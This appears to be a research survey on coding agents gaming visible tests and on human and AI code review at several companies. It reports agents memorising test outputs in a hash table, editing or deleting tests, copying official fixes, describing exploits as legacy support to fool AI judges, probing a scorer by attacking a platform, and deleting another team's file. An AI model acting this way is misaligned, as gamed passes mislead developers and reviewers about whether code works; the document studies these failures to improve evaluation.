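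Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, despite similar visible scores. Longer programs also had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size is a poor predictor of the gap for any single task (R² = 0.21).

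Part of the trend could be due to the long tasks having fewer visible tests per line of code, rather than to length itself. The long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53. That is one test per 840 lines instead of one per 100.

### The compiler that memorised its tests

The most blatant exploit came from Codex on the C compiler task. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and returned the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

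Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program, AIDE, ranked versions by visible score, so it chose the hash table, much as the scoring bug determined the winner in the example with 150 candidates.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never connected them. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues include this failure in their "reward hacking gap" but say it is not deliberate. A developer who relies on the visible tests gets a broken database either way, but an instruction not to cheat is unlikely to help when the agent never connected the parts.

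The gap also has problems as a measure. A program that passes nothing has a gap of zero. An agent that had never seen the visible tests might also have a gap, because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. Only a comparison with such agents would show how much of the gap comes from working towards the tests. Zhao and colleagues report that more search did not close the gap and often made the worst cases worse. Some growth in the gap is automatic, because an early version that passes few visible tests cannot have a large one.

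SpecBench also tested a compiler that wasn't built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, working towards an established suite of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that it should have refused to compile, which the established suite does not include. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed over 97%. This is good evidence for large test suites, because the compiler worked well on the kinds of input that the suite covered, though it did badly on a kind that the suite left out.

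Showing agents more tests did not always help. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent can build the program but has had no indication that something is missing.

### Tests that contradict the task

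SpecBench cannot easily distinguish an exploit from an incomplete program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the written task. A language model altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. For instance, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, and an agent that follows them scores zero.

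GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value in the tests had changed, and 54% of those with an added test that contradicted an existing one. It passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special cases for the tested inputs or changed how the program compared values.

The altered tests left no honest way to pass, so these results show what happens when a filter and a task conflict, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work. OpenAI's audits suggest that such conflicts are common in the benchmarks themselves.

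Simple changes to the set-up made a large difference to how often agents cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, although o3 still cheated on 33%. On the SWE-bench version, giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved performance, but didn't prevent the other exploits.

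In the same experiment, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across models on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Whether retries are worth allowing depends on how many of a developer's tests are wrong.

### Held-out tests compared with AI judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that game visible tests, and its conclusion seems to conflict with SpecBench. The agents worked on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and could read and edit the test files. The three methods were holding back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, having language models judge the finished code, and checking whether the agent had changed the test files. People reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

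The judges did well on the 145 problems with clear, correct tests, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The held-out tests added little. Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one: 7 were reward hacking, 3 were heuristics that worked for only some inputs, and 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests. Checking for file edits was even less useful with the three commercial agents in the study. It flagged one altered test script, from a run whose solution was correct anyway, and five cases in which Gemini CLI had deleted the tests after passing them.

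The results differ mainly because the held-out tests came from different sources. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same suite as the visible tests, so the held-out tests couldn't check anything the suite didn't cover. A random sample is good at exposing memorised answers, and no solution with hardcoded answers passed the held-out tests on a clear problem. But it is much worse at catching code that is nearly right. A program that is wrong on 5% of the kinds of input tested would still pass ten held-out tests 60% of the time. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests for combinations that the visible suite left out. Their programs also had many parts to combine, whereas a contest solution is usually short.

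The two studies also looked for different things. Gabor and colleagues asked their judges whether an agent had gamed the tests. If the agent wrote a slow program without gaming the tests, a judge that clears it has answered correctly, but the program is still a false approval. Most of the failures in SpecBench involve no gaming, so even a perfect detector of gaming would miss them.

AI judges also do worse on larger code. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where tasks involve several files. Some agents described an exploit as support for older versions of the software, and the judge accepted the explanation. The near-perfect result in *EvilGenie* is also based on only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not review most of the unflagged submissions. A developer could reasonably use a judge to look for gaming and separately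 written tests to look for code that does not work.

### Reinforcement learning and shortcuts

The agents in these studies worked towards the tests while solving a task, but training can also push models to do this. Zhang's small models learned no new exploits from training on weak tests, though they wrote only short functions, which gave them few exploits to discover.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models with more freedom, on multi-step work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The environment has weaknesses that Thaman considers typical of public benchmarks, such as grading information stored where the agent can read it. The benchmark applies a set of rules to the logs of each run to detect shortcuts, including copied answers, skipped steps and altered checks. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to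 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The two models share an architecture and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but their post-training differs. V3's was mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. The comparison therefore rules out pretraining as the cause and suggests that reinforcement learning raises the rate.

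The comparison between R1-Zero and V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also went without the supervised fine-tuning that V3 received. R1-Zero's higher rate could come from rewards for shortcuts during training, or from the lack of examples of careful work. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which may give it more chances to notice a shortcut. To isolate the cause, researchers could train copies of one model on the same supervised examples, with and without reinforcement learning. They could then train a third copy with reinforcement learning on tests that are hard to exploit, to find out whether the method itself or the weakness of the tests was responsible. Thaman calls the comparison observational and says it needs repeating with other pairs of models.

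The paper's breakdown by family of tasks may not be reliable. The paper describes about 60 scored steps per model in each family, so a single shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%, yet it lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3. This discrepancy is too small to explain the difference between the two models.

Other developers' models differ in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning and took shortcuts in 0% of runs, so such training does not always produce a model that takes shortcuts in these tasks.

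*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tested what versions of o3 did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

Thaman also tried to repair the environment. Protecting the grading files, checking each step and restricting what the agent could read cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. Making the tasks harder raised the rate from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, although the available shortcuts were the same. A low rate on easy tasks may therefore underestimate the rate on hard ones.

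### Passes that agents did not earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in benchmarks that developers already use. They had language models examine 3,810 passing runs from five benchmark suites and label a pass "unearned" if the agent had not done the intended task. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a deliberate exploit that affected the grade.

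On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the change came from agents that found the official fix in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent falls to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet varied between runs. The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. This explains only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's rate, since Fable 5's rate is still 67% on the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

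A copied fix is usually good code, so these passes differ from the false approvals in SpecBench. But they make the benchmark score overstate what the agent can do on a problem that nobody has solved yet. A developer who uses that score to choose a model or training method may choose badly.

Repairs can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used, and repeating the agent's commands no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent found the protected material in another place. After they removed that copy too, the agent didn't reach the material in any of the next attempts. They give detailed case studies of only three repairs, but this one supports testing a repaired filter with new attempts as well as the old exploit.

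Audits of this kind probably undercount cheating. The UK AI Security Institute treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss cases. In its review of old benchmark runs, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its AI reviewer flagged. This removes false alarms but does not find cases the AI reviewer missed.

Some agents also study the filter itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

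### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range of rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
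| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between them mean little. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than gaming a filter. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

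Even so, cheating rates differed between models by a factor of nearly eighty on the same scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents game every filter. Every model cheated in some runs, so a developer cannot assume that an agent is completely honest, but the best models seldom cheat. The rate also depends on the setting. In *BaitBench* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs.

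A low cheating rate can still matter when the pipeline keeps only the best of many attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate applied independently to each of 150 attempts, there would be a 70% chance that at least one involved cheating, and the pipeline would adopt that attempt if the exploit gave it the highest score. A developer who takes a single attempt from the same model has a less than 1% chance of getting one that involves cheating, though that figure does not include programs that pass the visible tests without cheating but fail in use.

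## Human reviewers facing AI-written code

In most software projects, a person still has to approve code that passes its tests. Modern code review grew out of code inspection, a slower practice in which a team met to go through the code together. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists finding defects as only one of the aims of review. Teams also use it to improve working code, spread knowledge of the project and share responsibility for it.

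Code review had well-known weaknesses before coding agents existed. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft to make the point that review was never just about finding defects. It also describes a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, whose main difficulties were getting timely feedback, reviewing large changes, and understanding why the changes were made. Only 26% said they always wrote detailed descriptions of the code under review. Reviewers also often argued over minor issues and left more serious ones unexamined. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. Perfect review is therefore the wrong baseline for judging how people review AI-written code.

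### Tired reviewers and persuaded reviewers

Fatigue can cause a reviewer to approve a bad change without reading it properly. A reviewer can also read a bad change carefully and be convinced that it is right. Selection for approval produces this second kind of mistake, when an agent has learned to write changes that look right to reviewers.

A project's records can look the same whether a reviewer is approving changes unread or being fooled by more convincing bad ones. The filter in the earlier examples passes 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, so its precision is 67% when 30% of proposals are good. If a tired reviewer approves half of all changes unread and reviews the rest as before, 60% of bad changes pass and precision falls to 41%. If the reviewer reads everything, but bad changes have become convincing enough that 60% of them pass, precision falls to 40%.

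A tired reviewer doesn't favour any kind of change, so even one who reads nothing only lowers precision to 30%, the share of proposals that were good to begin with. Training an agent on a tired reviewer's verdicts would still improve it, only more slowly, because good changes continue to pass more often than bad ones. But training on a persuaded reviewer's verdicts can teach the agent to write more of the convincing bad changes, which also lowers the share of good proposals.

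Rest and extra staff also help only with the changes that reviewers approve unread. For every hundred proposals, the tired reviewer approves 42 bad changes, 35 of them unread. A rested colleague with the original error rates would catch 28 of those 35. The tired reviewer did read the other 7, and an error that convinced one careful reader will probably convince the next.

### Evaluators misled by a trained model

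The best-known experiment on persuasion used models that are now very weak. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no instruction to deceive, would make a language model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. In RLHF, developers train a language model to score well with a reward model.

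In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote short Python programs. Ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

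Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

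| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The middle column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares mistakes on the same questions. In the worst case, evaluators did worse than chance.

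Fatigue does not explain these results. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder for evaluators to catch. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% and still failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their tests, which these programs were more likely to pass.

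The programming result is close to the test-gaming in SpecBench because the model learned to pass simple tests, the kind its evaluators wrote. Neither task trained the model directly on the evaluators' verdicts, but the stand-in for human judgment was realistic. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators and the full test suite.

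When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading task probably overstates the danger to code review. Its passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, and a person might read only 700 words in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's own quotations, some of which it had made up. A maintainer who knows the project and can postpone a decision is in a better position. The programming task is closer to review, but it had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce persuasive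 errors, but it is a poor guide to how many today's coding agents make.

### Heavier review loads at Microsoft

By 2026 the amount of code was a more immediate problem for reviewers. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They describe the company only as a large multinational, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the first was an intern there. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and 9% responded.

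Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding said how often they now had certain experiences compared with then.

| Experience in review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
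| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change was merged before the reviewer got to it | 19% | 14% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for changes merged before the reviewer got to them. Fifty-six percent found review more mentally draining than before, and 24% disagreed. One interviewee said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests, and another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

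Most of this evidence points to fatigue. Reviewers have more to read and feel hurried, and many know they are reading less thoroughly than they would like. A reviewer misled by a convincing error would not know it, so surveying reviewers is a poor way to detect persuasion.

The last row of the table is a possible exception. According to the survey, descriptions have improved even though authors can explain their changes less often. A clear description used to be some evidence that the author understood the code, but a language model can write one for any change, including a bad one. If reviewers still treat a good description as a sign of good code, they will approve more bad changes, as causal Goodhart predicts. The improvement may also be genuine, since an accurate description makes errors easier to find. The survey had no question about whether the descriptions were accurate.

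Reviewers are also becoming less able to rely on an author's track record. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when an author usually wrote code that worked, but now scrutinizes every pull request as if an intern had written it. This is sensible when reviewers do not know how closely the author has read the agent's work. Reviewers who have not adjusted will give unread AI code the light review that the author earned by personally writing good code. The 2014 analysis of pull requests found a strong effect of social connections, which suggests that this habit could be common.

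Fatigue and persuasion can also reinforce each other. A tired reviewer relies more on passing tests, tidy descriptions and familiar names, all of which an agent can supply or borrow without improving the code. These shortcuts may favour some kinds of change over others, even if fatigue alone does not.

The interviews include one clear false approval. An AI-written fix solved the reported problem in an email product but broke something in how nearly everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. Interviewees said such changes often pass tests and builds, and that finding the fault requires knowing the surrounding system.

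Newman and colleagues did not measure the quality of merged code, so their study does not show how common such cases are. Only 242 to 317 people answered each comparison question. The interview and survey results also differ in places. Interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes across pull requests more often, while survey respondents reported seeing them less often. This may be because the interviewees had heavier loads and one group of them worked on older code. In another part of the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their own reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse.

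Among the measures respondents said had helped most, the most popular was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, which 27% put in their top two. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came next, at 26%. Self-review removes some bad proposals before they reach the filter, which would help against both problems. Context saves a tired reviewer time, but an agent can write a persuasive account of its intent as easily as a plain description of it.

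### Longer reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews became longer, with more comments and more requests for changes, after firms adopted AI coding agents. If most reviewers had responded to the extra load by rubber-stamping, the reverse would have happened. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares changes at firms after they adopted the agents with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all, and assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths.

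After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, reports that review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests with requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13%. These figures match the direction of the changes described in Chen and Stratton's abstract.

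A November version of the paper extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. Lines of code rose by 44% and the labour spent on review by an estimated 43.4%, so review effort per line stayed about the same. Two days before publishing this summary, Woodruff had published an essay saying that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code, a claim he withdrew after reading the paper.

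The increase in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments, according to Pipeline Mag. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and the same share applies at the average firm that adopted agents, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request than before. AI reviewers are less able to account for the 12-point increase in requests for changes. They appeared on 10.8% of pull requests, so they could not account for the whole increase even if they had requested changes every time.

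Equally strict reviewers can request changes more often and still approve more bad code if the drafts get worse. Suppose reviewers send back 5% of good pull requests and 80% of bad ones. If 89% of pull requests are good, reviewers request changes on 13% of them and approve about 2 bad ones per hundred pull requests at first review. If only 73% are good, they request changes on 25% and approve about 5 bad ones per hundred. Barnett's finding that merged changes by agents are more likely to need a later fix is consistent with this.

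Another possibility is that reviewers became stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-written commits caused outages, the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code. According to Pipeline Mag, the only person who could approve changes on that engineer's project looked at them about once a week. A rule like this lengthens reviews even if the quality of the drafts stays the same. The company also discovered its false approvals and tightened the filter, though this is one account from 21 interviews.

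Bug reports can help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers had kept the same standards while drafts got much worse, more bugs should have reached users. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and the estimate was slightly negative. This is encouraging evidence that human review held up at these firms. But Woodruff points out that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages, and that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Some bugs also take months to appear, and the data end in August 2026.

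The Microsoft survey and the Jellyfish data can both be right, because a reviewer can spend more time on a pull request and still feel that the review was not thorough if the change needs more checking than it used to. However, Pipeline Mag reports no significant change in the size of pull requests in the Jellyfish data, while Houck reports a 64% rise in the median size in an analysis by his own company, DX. Part of this difference may come from the method, because comparing firms that have adopted agents with firms that have not leaves out any growth common to both.

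*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar loss between code and finished software. According to Pipeline Mag, the study covered more than 500,000 developers on GitHub and found that autonomous agents raised commits by 240% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still depend on people. They also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, while total use did not rise. Some software that gets through every human stage may therefore still be of little value to anyone, and bug reports would miss this kind of failure.

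### Changes that skip human review at Meta

Slow review limits software output, so companies have strong reasons to shorten it. Woodruff reports a simulation from the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Organisations have reacted in opposite ways. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request.

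*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes. If other changes grew in size as much as the human-submitted ones, the amount of code each developer submits would roughly triple. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

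Meta's RADAR system picks out changes that seem safe enough to merge without a human reviewer. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of a production incident, an AI reviewer and automated tests. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

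These figures do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles only changes it has already classed as low-risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10%. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

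Unlike ordinary review, however, RADAR uses later outcomes. Much of the AI-written code it handles comes from preset prompts, each for one type of change, such as removing unused code. A prompt's changes can skip human review only if its earlier changes caused no production incidents over the previous 60 days and developers seldom reverted or rejected them. A type of change that looks convincing but causes trouble should therefore lose its exemption from human review, which gives some protection against selection for approval. This covers only harm that appears within 60 days and that somebody traces back to the change. Because RADAR selects for prompts with few reverts and incidents, these are also no longer a fully independent check on it.

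Removing easy changes from the queue gives reviewers more time for difficult ones, but it may also leave fewer people able to review the difficult ones. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. People gain some of that knowledge by reviewing, and according to Houck, the RADAR team itself warns that automated review could weaken it. The Microsoft survey shows no clear sign of such a loss so far. In that survey, 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

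## Automated code review at Anthropic

AI reviewers read every change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a classifier decides whether a person must also approve it. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, so the author and the reviewer of a change are usually versions of the same model. Anthropic's staff also use Claude Code in their work, which makes it part of the pipeline for later Claude models.

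Anthropic reduced human review gradually. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its AI reviewer commented on nearly every pull request in the company but could not approve any. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the reviewer. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer later said they would have missed it. By July, according to Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, Claude alone increasingly reviewed changes to the product's "outer layers", while people still reviewed the most critical changes by hand (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

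### From first draft to release

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process as it stood in October. Review begins before there is a pull request. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code). A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.

Once the pull request is open, continuous integration checks the code's types, runs the tests on several platforms and packages the program. Any failure blocks the merge. Claude agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the ones that survive the vote by severity. A separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review also block the merge. In the product Anthropic sells, by contrast, findings neither approve nor block a pull request,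 according to Anthropic's *Code Review*.

The classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier that requires approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer and blogger paddo (2026), lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control continuous integration among these parts, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

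Approved changes enter a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again, because two changes that work separately can fail together. After merging, a change is controlled by a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without altering the code. Anthropic's employees use the change first, followed by users who have chosen to receive the latest version, and later by users on the stable version. If something breaks, the team can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the change, which removes it from the codebase.

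New features must also pass a usage filter before release. Wu told Willison that a feature must attract a set number of active users inside Anthropic and keep enough of them. This can stop software that works but that nobody wants, a problem that tests and code reviewers are poorly suited to catching.

The team aims for most pull requests to need at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

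Anthropic's main repository is separate from Claude Code's and has grown faster. Anthropic (2026) reports about 2,500 merges a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) includes an annotated copy of Anthropic's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Anthropic also replaced its pull requests with a new kind of change request during the summer. If these are smaller, some of the growth comes from splitting the same work into more pieces. Research jobs run on code from the main repository, so it is closer to model training than Claude Code's is, but the revert figure does not cover it.

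### What the revert rate can show

Reverts are a reasonable independent check because they come after approval and usually follow a failure that the filter missed. If the AI reviewers had started approving changes with too little scrutiny as the volume grew, the share of changes reverted should have risen. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges roughly doubled as AI came to write most of its code, and that incidents grew about in proportion. The risk per change there stayed about the same, whereas visible failures per change fell at Claude Code.

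The total number of failures may not have gone down. If pull requests had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts in September than in June. Both of Wang's figures are lower bounds, so the total could have risen or fallen.

A bad change can also avoid a revert if the team turns off its flag or repairs it with another change. If the team relied more on those remedies in September, the share of reverts would have fallen without any improvement in the code. Timing could also have lowered the September share, because a September change had at most six weeks to fail before Wang's post appeared on October 15, while a June change had at least fifteen. Counting reverts within a fixed period after each merge would remove this bias.

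A shift towards easier changes could produce the whole drop. Suppose that in June the team merged 50 changes to the core of the product and reverted 5% of them, and merged 50 changes to the outer layers and reverted 1% of those. The overall revert rate would be 3%. If the team merged 200 outer changes in September and everything else stayed the same, the rate would fall by 40%, to 1.8%, although neither kind of change had become safer. There is some reason to expect such a shift, because by July an agent that works from the team's chat channels was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, and Wu said that engineers still preferred to use Claude Code directly for their most complex tasks.

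The proposals may also have improved. Anthropic released several new models between June and September, and The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that Anthropic's internal data showed AI-written code catching up with human code in quality by mid-2026. Suppose the filter stays the same as in the earlier examples, passing 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If the good share of proposals rises from 30% to 46%, the bad share of approved changes falls by 40%. If this explanation is right, the codebase still benefits, but because of better proposals rather than better review.

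Reverts are least informative about slow harm. A change that makes an agent slightly worse at long tasks may never cause a failure that anyone traces back to it, and neither may a change that copies a rule into three places that someone must remember to update together. An error in evaluation code can be worse, since it can lead researchers to adopt the wrong training method while everything appears to work. According to The Executive Brief, Anthropic has warned that undetected errors could compound over successive agent sessions and get past human reviewers.

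The team also uses the revert rate to decide how much human review it can remove. It will tend to keep arrangements under which reverts stay low, including any that reduce reverts without reducing bad changes. Meta's RADAR has the same weakness.

### More than fifty rounds of review

Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly fixes what a reviewer finds and updates the pull request before its author returns. This saves the author time, but two agents can keep reviewing and fixing indefinitely without anyone deciding that they should. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight.

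A loop like this may never end if each set of fixes introduces, on average, at least one new problem that the reviewer reports. In paddo's project, a refund pull request went through many rounds of review, and the reviewer found more bugs each time. Many were real, but paddo suspects that some came from the previous round's fixes. False alarms alone are less likely to keep a loop going. A reviewer that raised a false alarm in 90% of rounds would still pass a perfect change after ten rounds on average, and only about one perfect change in 200 would need more than fifty.

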